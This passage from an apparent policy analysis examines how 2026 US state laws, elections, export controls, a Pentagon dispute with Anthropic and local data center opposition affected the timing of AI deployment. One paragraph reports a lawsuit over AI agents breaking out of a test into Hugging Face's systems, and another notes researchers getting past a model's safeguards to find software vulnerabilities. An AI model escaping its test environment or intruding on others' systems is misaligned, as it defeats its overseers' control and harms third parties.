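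| October 2026 | The attorney general holds a hearing on draft rules | January 1, 2027 on paper, with enforcement still suspended |

Colorado changed the law's duties as well as its dates. The replacement drops the original requirements that companies run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. A company that uses AI in a decision covered by the law must instead tell the person beforehand, explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. EPIC objected that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Those requirements had never taken effect, but companies had spent two years preparing for them.

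Federal pressure may have hastened the rewrite, but Colorado also had its own reasons for it, and the two are hard to separate. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026, arguing that the law forced developers to build the state's preferred viewpoints into their products. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side through the task force that Trump had ordered, and the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while legislators worked on a new version. But Polis had invited changes when he signed the original law in 2024, long before the executive order, according to LexBlog. The Colorado House passed the replacement by 57 votes to 6 (PPC Land, 2026), which suggests that dissatisfaction with the old law was widespread.

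The suspension also covers the replacement law. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the court's order, which bars the attorney general from pursuing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The new law takes effect on January 1, but when enforcement can begin depends on when the judge rules. If the ruling came in March 2027, for example, the attorney general could not pursue a company for violations in January and February.

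The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for a further delay, with no duty under the rules applying until twelve months after their final publication. The attorney general's office had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that such a statement does not bind the office and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. Granting the request would delay the duties until around the end of 2027, almost two years after the original date.

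Colorado is a good example of the option value of waiting. An employer that bought a tool to rank job applicants in 2025 and immediately set up a full risk-management programme would have spent money on a requirement that never took effect. An employer that waited until May 2026 could have avoided that expense. But a third employer could have used the tool in 2025 with no such programme without violating Colorado's AI Act, because the Act was not yet in force. We cannot tell from theory alone which course most employers took.

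Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry had warned that companies would avoid Colorado because of the original law. That warning was a prediction about a law that never took effect, and neither it nor Davis Wright Tremaine's detailed account of the rewrite identifies a product that Coloradans received late. The replacement law regulates decisions made with AI from its starting date and does not prevent developers from selling their products before then.

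Other states added their own requirements. Mills reports that since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has required employers to say in their formal mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved. This gives the public more information about automation, but employers can comply without delaying AI deployment.

California also sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. Filing the suit imposes no new duty, but a judgment or settlement could, and that might affect how OpenAI tests its models before release. The date and terms of either are unknown. Because a suit of this kind needs no new AI statute, even a complete federal ban on state AI laws might not have prevented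 it.

### The 2026 elections

The dispute over preemption drew large sums into the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets significant funding from Anthropic. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats.

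Their most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten an author of a law it disliked, and the defeat may discourage other state legislators from writing one. But it did not gain a clear ally in Congress, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

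In November, Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive race also failed. Groups linked to it had spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

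Leading the Future's campaign can be read more favorably, because it put most of its general election money into safe seats. Donors who back likely winners usually want those politicians to listen to them afterwards, and a few defeats elsewhere do not make that money worthless. The network also ended the campaign with just over $20 million left to spend.

Public First's interpretation probably attributes too much to AI. Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either camp lost. If voters had been punishing candidates for their views on AI regulation, the Republicans whom Public First supported should have done better. A general swing to the Democrats explains both sets of losses more simply. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign.

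Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so a federal law that simply removes state protections has become much less likely. A stricter federal standard has better prospects, but Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), that preemption would require agreement between the parties, which is at least as true after the election. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to persist even if Congress adopts a federal standard.

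Technology shares fell by $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, and Smith interprets the fall as a response to the new political landscape. The timing supports this, but investors learned several things at once. A Democratic Congress may change taxes and competition policy as well as AI rules, and on the same day voters rejected data centers in almost every local ballot measure about them. Company results and interest rates also move technology shares. Investors who had expected a Democratic victory would already have sold some shares, so the size of the fall is not an accurate measure of the election's effect.

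The frontier rules under debate would hardly explain the loss in market value. Under the June draft, a developer that broke the safety requirements every day for a year would have owed at most $365 million. The four developers that Tech Times named would together have owed at most about $1.5 billion, less than a thousandth of the loss. Complying with the rules would also cost money, but investors who sold because of politics must have feared something much larger than audits and incident reports. Share prices can also fall because investors expect lower profits from products that arrive on time.

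### Legal dates and launch dates

Industry's main argument about delay is that each additional state law makes it harder to launch a product nationwide. Trump said in his executive order that a patchwork of 50 regimes burdens start-ups in particular. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that the patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time.

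The argument is plausible, but it tends to equate cost with delay. Suppose ten states each require four months of preparation. A large company can assign a team to each state and launch everywhere after four months, so more laws raise its costs, but its launch date depends only on the slowest state. A start-up with one lawyer might have to prepare for one state at a time, which would take 40 months unless the laws were similar enough to share most of the work. The start-up could also launch in the other 40 states first. A patchwork of state laws should therefore delay small firms more than large ones and lead to different launch dates in different states.

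The main documents in favour of preemption contain no evidence of this kind. The executive order criticises "cumbersome regulation" but names no product that a state law delayed, and it attributes trillions of dollars of investment to the administration's policies. The sponsors' announcements of the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act do not name one either. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin predicts that 50 different laws would make the United States fall behind China.

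The most specific figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which estimates that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035 (S&P Global, 2025). The money would come from cheaper government purchasing and from taxes on an AI-driven rise in productivity. The estimate depends on how much state laws would hold AI back, which is disputed.

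Opponents of preemption have stronger evidence for their claim that it would remove protections. Trahan's office itself confirmed that the June draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Companies in Colorado no longer face the impact assessments the state had planned, although the state's own legislature dropped them. Both examples concern companies' duties and do not show whether companies launched anything sooner as a result.

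Deadlock in Congress may also speed up deployment, much as the wait for Britain's promised law left developers free to release models there, because American companies can generally sell an AI system without permission unless a law requires it. Carson argues that states have had to step in while Congress stalled. Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, urged Congress to act "before this technology outruns us".

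How much time deadlock saves depends on what the missing law would have required. A duty to publish a report on launch day would have taken a developer little time, while a ban on release before an auditor approves the model could delay it by months. Most of the duties in the June draft and in the state frontier laws are closer to the reporting duty. The argument that deadlock speeds deployment is stronger for the release of models than for their adoption, because unsettled rules can also make buyers wait. For both, it lacks a dated example of a product that a federal law would have delayed.

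So far, there is firm evidence only that the fight over state laws has changed legal dates, most clearly when Colorado postponed the duties in its AI law by eleven months. The clearest interruption of American AI products in 2026 came from outside this dispute. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which changed when customers could use them.

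Comparing states could show more, as comparing iPhones and Macs did for Siri AI. If sellers of hiring software offer a new feature in Utah but not in Colorado after January 1, 2027, the Colorado law will be a likely cause. If they launch it in both states on the same day, the law may still have delayed the launch everywhere, although Colorado's market is probably too small for that.

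## Government interventions: models withdrawn, limited or denied chips

Between June 12 and July 9, 2026, the federal government interrupted or limited public access to the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI without any new law from Congress. Both companies dated each step in their announcements, so the length of the interruptions is clear. The interruptions were much harder to predict because the government acted through private letters and requests.

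### June and July 2026

President Trump's June 2 order on AI and cybersecurity, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does.

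A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

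Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that they could do the same tasks. The company has an interest in calling the problem minor, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that Anthropic had trained, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests.

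On June 26, a second letter allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models the same day but limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes this limit to a government request. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the broad release of GPT-5.6 to July 9.

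| Model | Who went without it | For how long | Stated legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All users | 19 days (June 12 to July 1) | Export control law |
| Mythos 5 | Approved US organisations | 14 days (June 12 to 26) | Export control law |
| Mythos 5 | Other Glasswing partners | 19 days or more | Export control law |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except selected partners | 13 days (June 26 to July 9) | None; OpenAI agreed to a request |

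The June 12 letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a 2018 law that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets it require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff.

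Commerce often sends such letters to chip companies, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's lawyers add that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department concluded that using software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

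One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason for withdrawing it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. In giving that reason, he did not give up the department's claim to authority, so the department could send a similar letter about another model.

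### Voluntary cooperation or licensing

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps amount to licensing because the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Anthropic's experience gives other developers a reason to agree to requests that are formally voluntary. Conner notes that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6's release two weeks after the directive, and that Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

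Some of the criticism made by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also comes from the right. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an earlier White House request to Anthropic about Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The request had no specific legal authority behind it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) contends that the June order was really setting up compulsory preapproval, and treats the limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

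The administration says the framework is voluntary, and its order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. According to a separate analysis in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and courts would probably have quickly stopped an attempt. This limit supports the administration's reading of the order, but it also explains why an administration that wanted control over releases might prefer to make requests. A source told Axios that companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

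Neither case fully matches an ordinary licensing system, in which a company needs permission before it sells a product and faces a penalty for selling without it. Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreigners, but only after launch, and under export law rather than the framework. OpenAI held back before launch, but no law required it to. The two cases are close to licensing only if OpenAI believed it would be treated like Anthropic if it refused, which is plausible and supported by the timing. A better test would be a case in which a developer refused a request and released its model anyway.

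Both interventions also took place before officials finished the framework, which reportedly happened in early August. The interventions may therefore reflect improvisation more than a settled system. OpenAI wrote in June that it did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default", and that it was working with the administration on a repeatable process.

### Forecasting a release without the criteria

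The Trump administration has completed an AI testing framework but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists unanswered questions about the framework, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding details in early November.

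A forecaster predicting a new model's release has to estimate several things that a published rule would settle. These include whether the model is capable enough to be covered, which is decided by a classified test, and how long trusted partners will have the model to themselves. The government may also want less than the full 30 days. If a developer gave the government 30 days and then limited the model to partners for 13 days, as OpenAI did, the public would wait 43 days. Some of that wait would not delay the release if the developer used it for safety tests it would have run anyway.

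Secrecy can therefore make a release date harder to predict even if it shortens the expected delay. A published rule requiring exactly 30 days of review for every frontier model would add no uncertainty. If unpublished criteria instead gave a model a 50% chance of no delay, a 30% chance of a 14-day delay, and a 20% chance of a 90-day delay while the developer built new safeguards, the expected delay would fall to about 22 days (0.3 × 14 + 0.2 × 90), but the standard deviation would rise from zero to about 34 days. These probabilities are invented, and anyone outside the government would have difficulty estimating the real ones.

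A developer can cooperate with governments and still be unsure when its model will be available. Anthropic worked with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for weeks before it launched Fable 5, and they spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. The directive still arrived three days after the launch. On June 12, Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding and promised to restore access as soon as possible, but it could not give a date, and the interruption could have lasted a weekend or many months. Forecasters therefore have to estimate both when a model will be released and whether it will stay available.

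It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, because a detailed list of the attacks that worry the government could help attackers, and developers might train their models to score just below a published threshold. But the government could announce deadlines, a right of appeal and its grounds for withdrawing a model without revealing those details. Lawyers at Mayer Brown suggest that Commerce could also publish a control specifying which technical features of a model concern it. Such a control might hold back more models than the government has so far, but developers could plan for it.

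An outage of two or three weeks hardly matters to a forecast that looks several years ahead, but it can matter more to a business deciding whether to depend on a model. A company that had moved its customer service to Fable 5 on June 10 would have had to move it back two days later. Other buyers may respond by keeping a second supplier or waiting. An article in Lawfare argues that sudden withdrawals lead foreign businesses and governments to treat American AI as a risk and look elsewhere. It notes that Chinese models with openly available weights, which users can download and run themselves, account for about 61% of usage among the top models on the platform OpenRouter, up from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024. Most of that growth cannot be a response to a three-week outage in June, and low prices probably explain much of it. The article's argument is more convincing as a prediction of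 what cautious buyers will do next.

### Release to selected organisations

When a developer gives a model only to chosen organisations, whether the model has been deployed depends on the definition. A power company or software firm could already use GPT-5.6 on June 26 if it was one of OpenAI's partners, but a small business had to wait until July 9. A forecast question about whether OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 by June 30 would have needed to specify whether release to partners counted. The gap between limited and general release is larger for Mythos 5, because Anthropic never put it on general sale.

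Recording Mythos 5 as a delayed product would be misleading, since the public could use the same underlying model through Fable 5. If Anthropic had been forced to sell Mythos 5 to everyone or to nobody, it might well have chosen nobody, so a restricted release can bring a capability into use earlier for a few organisations. The June order encourages this by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

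The same restriction can have different causes at different times. Anthropic chose to limit Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on June 9. After June 12 it could not serve even them, and from June 26 the government decided which partners could regain access. A limit set by a company will probably end for different reasons than one set by an official. A company will tend to widen access when its safeguards improve or a competitor catches up. An official may also consider foreign policy, or who would be blamed for an attack.

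OpenAI's case is harder to classify. Sam Altman wrote on the day of the preview that it replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", which would make the government responsible for all 13 days. But OpenAI's announcement also attributes the "phased release" to the model's greater capabilities and the limits of its safety tests, so the company might have staged the launch for a few days anyway. Altman was also speaking to customers who had expected the model that day, which gave him some reason to stress the government's role. Still, his statement is unusually direct evidence, because companies seldom disclose the launch date they had planned before a government stepped in.

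Conner is also concerned that officials could choose the trusted partners for political reasons. He imagines the Republican National Committee getting a new model before an election while the Democratic National Committee does not. Nothing suggests that this has happened. If officials did choose partners this way, a forecaster would need to know an organisation's political standing to predict when it could use a model.

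### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Just Security wrote that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic in June. It added that some people suspected a connection with the company's earlier conflict with the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) over how the military may use Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes that conflict in detail.

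American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It believed Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. The limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

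In January 2026, Hegseth made "any lawful use" a condition of every AI contract the department signs. Vendors could plan for that requirement, but the penalty for refusing it was much less predictable. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. A forecaster that week would have had to consider a ban, forced supply and a last-minute deal as possible outcomes.

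Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company. Talks still continued for several days, and the department wrote that the two sides were "very close".

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, but found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She also noted that the government was still discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

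A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, however, declined in April to pause the other designation, though it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treats a contractor's openly stated restrictions as a supply chain risk.

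Anthropic then asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. On November 20, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the judges would probably agree, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and agreeing to rehear a case does not settle it. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force for now, as does a California ruling that a parallel designation was illegal.

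Hegseth's announcement seemed to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic, but government lawyers later told the California court that it was much narrower. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and even as a general tool for writing software for its national security systems. These assurances covered only the designation in the California case. After the September ruling, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, warned that more kinds of conduct could now make a company a supply chain risk. Contractors that want to avoid trouble may therefore drop Claude even where it is allowed.

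The dispute probably changed which AI the military uses more than when it uses AI. According to Conner, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. The dispute also reversed Claude's deployment after more than a year of use. Deployment forecasts seldom allow for such reversals because they usually assume that customers will keep a system they have adopted.

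### Chips for Chinese developers

An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Earlier controls had restricted shipments to China, but Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries over the internet.

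Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot may keep some access, because the rule requires licences and does not ban every rental. It could also use Chinese chips or find ways to train with less computing power. A company in its position might exaggerate the damage to win sympathy from officials, or play it down to reassure investors.

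If the forecast is right, the delay would be far longer than the ones in June. Moonshot's current gap between major releases would be roughly six months, so a customer who needed a capability two releases away would wait about a year at the old pace and at least two years at the new one. Because anyone can download an open model, the delay would also affect users outside China, unless another developer released something similar first. Other Chinese developers that rent the same kind of chips could fall behind at the same time.

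The chip rule's effect on releases will take months to appear. Moonshot may already have trained its next model, and at its old pace it would release it by about May 2027. If Moonshot hasn't released a model by then, possible explanations will include the rule and the ordinary difficulty of building a better model.

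## Local disputes: data centers and robotaxis

Export controls limit which developers can get computing power. Local politics can limit access to it too, when a town council or governor stops anyone from building the data centers that house the chips. States and cities also have some authority over robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Both disputes are easier to put dates on than the fight in Congress because they concern particular buildings and streets.

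### From a refused permit to slower adoption

When a council refuses a data center, the effect on AI deployment comes a year or two later. The developer that wanted the building then has fewer chips than it planned, and has to divide them between training new models and serving customers. Customers pay more or run into usage limits if it favours training, and its next model comes later if it favours them.

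If a developer has 10% less capacity than planned, and customers use about 1% less for every 1% rise in price, the developer would have to charge about 11% more to bring demand down to what it can serve. Customers for whom AI was barely worth the old price would leave first. A shortage therefore holds back a small firm's first experiments more than a system that already saves a bank millions.

A capacity shortfall also implies a delay. If capacity grows at a rate g per year and a fraction s of the planned capacity is missing, the developer is ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(1 + g) years behind its plan. S&P Global forecasts that the power demand of American data centers will rise 28% in 2026, to 82.3 gigawatts (GW). At that pace, a 10% shortfall delays the developer by about five months. The real delay would be shorter, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

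### Ballots, moratoria and cancellations

On midterm election day, November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states approved all but one of 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. A resident quoted by Fortune (2026) complained that a utility's customers, not the developer, pay for grid improvements. These complaints are not about what AI systems do, so settling the federal dispute over AI rules would probably not satisfy these voters.

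The measures varied in scope and legal force. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 21 in Ohio. Piqua, Urbana and several other Ohio towns banned data centers outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois questions were advisory. Towns that hold such a vote usually have organised opponents already, so we can't infer from the results how an average town would vote. But Trapnell also cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centers.

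Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, reports in *Q1 2026* that legislators in 14 states also proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026, and that Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline published alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

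Several organisations count the projects that opponents have stopped, but they count different things.

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
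| Relae | July to September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2026 to early October | Canceled | Not given | At least $260 billion |

The 2025 figures come from a May article in Fortune (2026), and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports data from Relae, a climate company that had counted seven stopped projects in the same quarter of 2025.

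Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the best available estimate of the value of data center projects canceled that year, because it excludes projects that were only delayed and draws on public records and a continuous survey of officials. Heatmap considers its figure an undercount, since only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But its total for the third quarter is twice Relae's, so the true figure is quite uncertain.

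Local opposition also does not cause every cancellation that follows it. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) breaks down Relae's 16 projects. Local governments formally denied seven and stopped four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Politics clearly stopped the first eleven. The developers that withdrew might have done so because of the protests, or because they had also failed to find power or a tenant.

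### Blocked capacity and planned capacity

The canceled investment is large but a small part of what developers plan to build. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. Heatmap's $260 billion in canceled projects is about 9% of that. Heatmap compares its figure with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centers and AI this year, but the canceled projects' budgets would have been spread over several years.

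Comparing electricity would be better than comparing budgets, which may or may not include the chips. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* reports that Heatmap counted 25 canceled projects in 2025, which would have used at least 4.7 GW. S&P Global's forecast implies that demand will grow by about 18 GW in 2026, so the 2025 cancellations equal about a quarter of a year's growth. The trackers give only dollar figures for 2026. A gigawatt of AI data center costs very roughly $10 billion without chips and $50 billion with them, so $260 billion could mean anything from 5 to 26 GW.

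The formula above gives a rough estimate of the delay. If developers lost 9% of all planned additions and replaced none of them, total capacity would be about 2% below plan after one year and 6% below after five. At 28% annual growth, those shortfalls are delays of about one month and three months. Heatmap estimates that roughly $1 trillion of projects face serious opposition and that about half of the projects opposed this year were canceled. If developers lost half of that $1 trillion, the delay after five years would be about six months.

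Those delays are modest for the country as a whole, but a single contested project has an even chance of being built, which is about as uncertain as it can be. A developer with many projects can average out that risk only if the projects succeed or fail independently. Ten independent 1 GW projects, each with an even chance, would yield 5 GW on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 GW. If one state decision settled all ten, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be 5 GW.

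A governor can make such a decision, as the governor of Texas did in August, and Congress could make one for the whole country. In November, the planning news site Planetizen reported that some leading House Democrats were urging a national moratorium.

### Political delay and the wait for power

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data center connections to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) until the state had audited the projects waiting to connect. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion.

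Many of those projects would have had to wait anyway. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) describes a queue nearly six times as large as the power demand of all American data centers. Developers could never have built most of the projects in it, and someone had to sort the serious requests from the speculative ones. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) explains that ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals. Abbott's order changed the timetable and added requirements, so only the delay caused by those changes counts as political.

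*Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026) notes that the order left out many other projects. On September 21, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes this as the latest of his escalating efforts to slow data centers before the election. By November 18, fifteen days after the election, regulators were reviewing those permits again, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026).

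The permit pause lasted about eight weeks at most. Its timing suggests an electoral motive, but the state was also nearing the end of its audit, which ERCOT had aimed to finish by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, August 2026). Developers could not have known in early September that the state would stop reviewing permits, or in October that it would start again in November. Abbott is leaving office, and his successor may take a different view.

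The pause on environmental permits probably mattered less than the pause on grid connections. A project that has to wait three years for a grid connection can lose eight weeks on its environmental permit and still open on the same day. A pause on connections is more likely to delay the opening, because the connection is often the last thing a data center is waiting for.

Nationally and abroad, politics is one of several causes of delay. The research firm Sightline Climate found that developers planned to complete 140 data centers with 16 GW of demand in 2026, and it expected 30% to 50% of them to be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline attributed the delays to power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed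 no signs of construction in February. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so most of that capacity would not be finished in 2026 even with immediate local approval.

Sightline did not say how much of the delay each cause accounts for. One could estimate this by comparing two projects with the same utility and equipment orders, only one of which is in a county with a moratorium. If both opened equally late, the moratorium would have made no difference.

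### Whether projects move elsewhere

When one town refuses a data center, the developer can build in another. If developers always did this, opposition would change where data centers are built but hardly affect the supply of computing power. The national figures fit this view fairly well. In October, after the worst quarter for cancellations so far, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledged the moratoria but found that construction was still growing fast. Developers also often propose more sites than they need, so a canceled project might never have been finished anyway.

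Some projects go ahead at their original sites despite local opposition. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune's May article.

Moving still takes time. A developer that gives up a site after a year of hearings has to find land, apply for another grid connection and seek approval from another council. If the new site opens 18 months after the old one would have, total supply eventually recovers, but customers have less capacity for those 18 months. The best sites, with spare power and fast network connections, are also limited.

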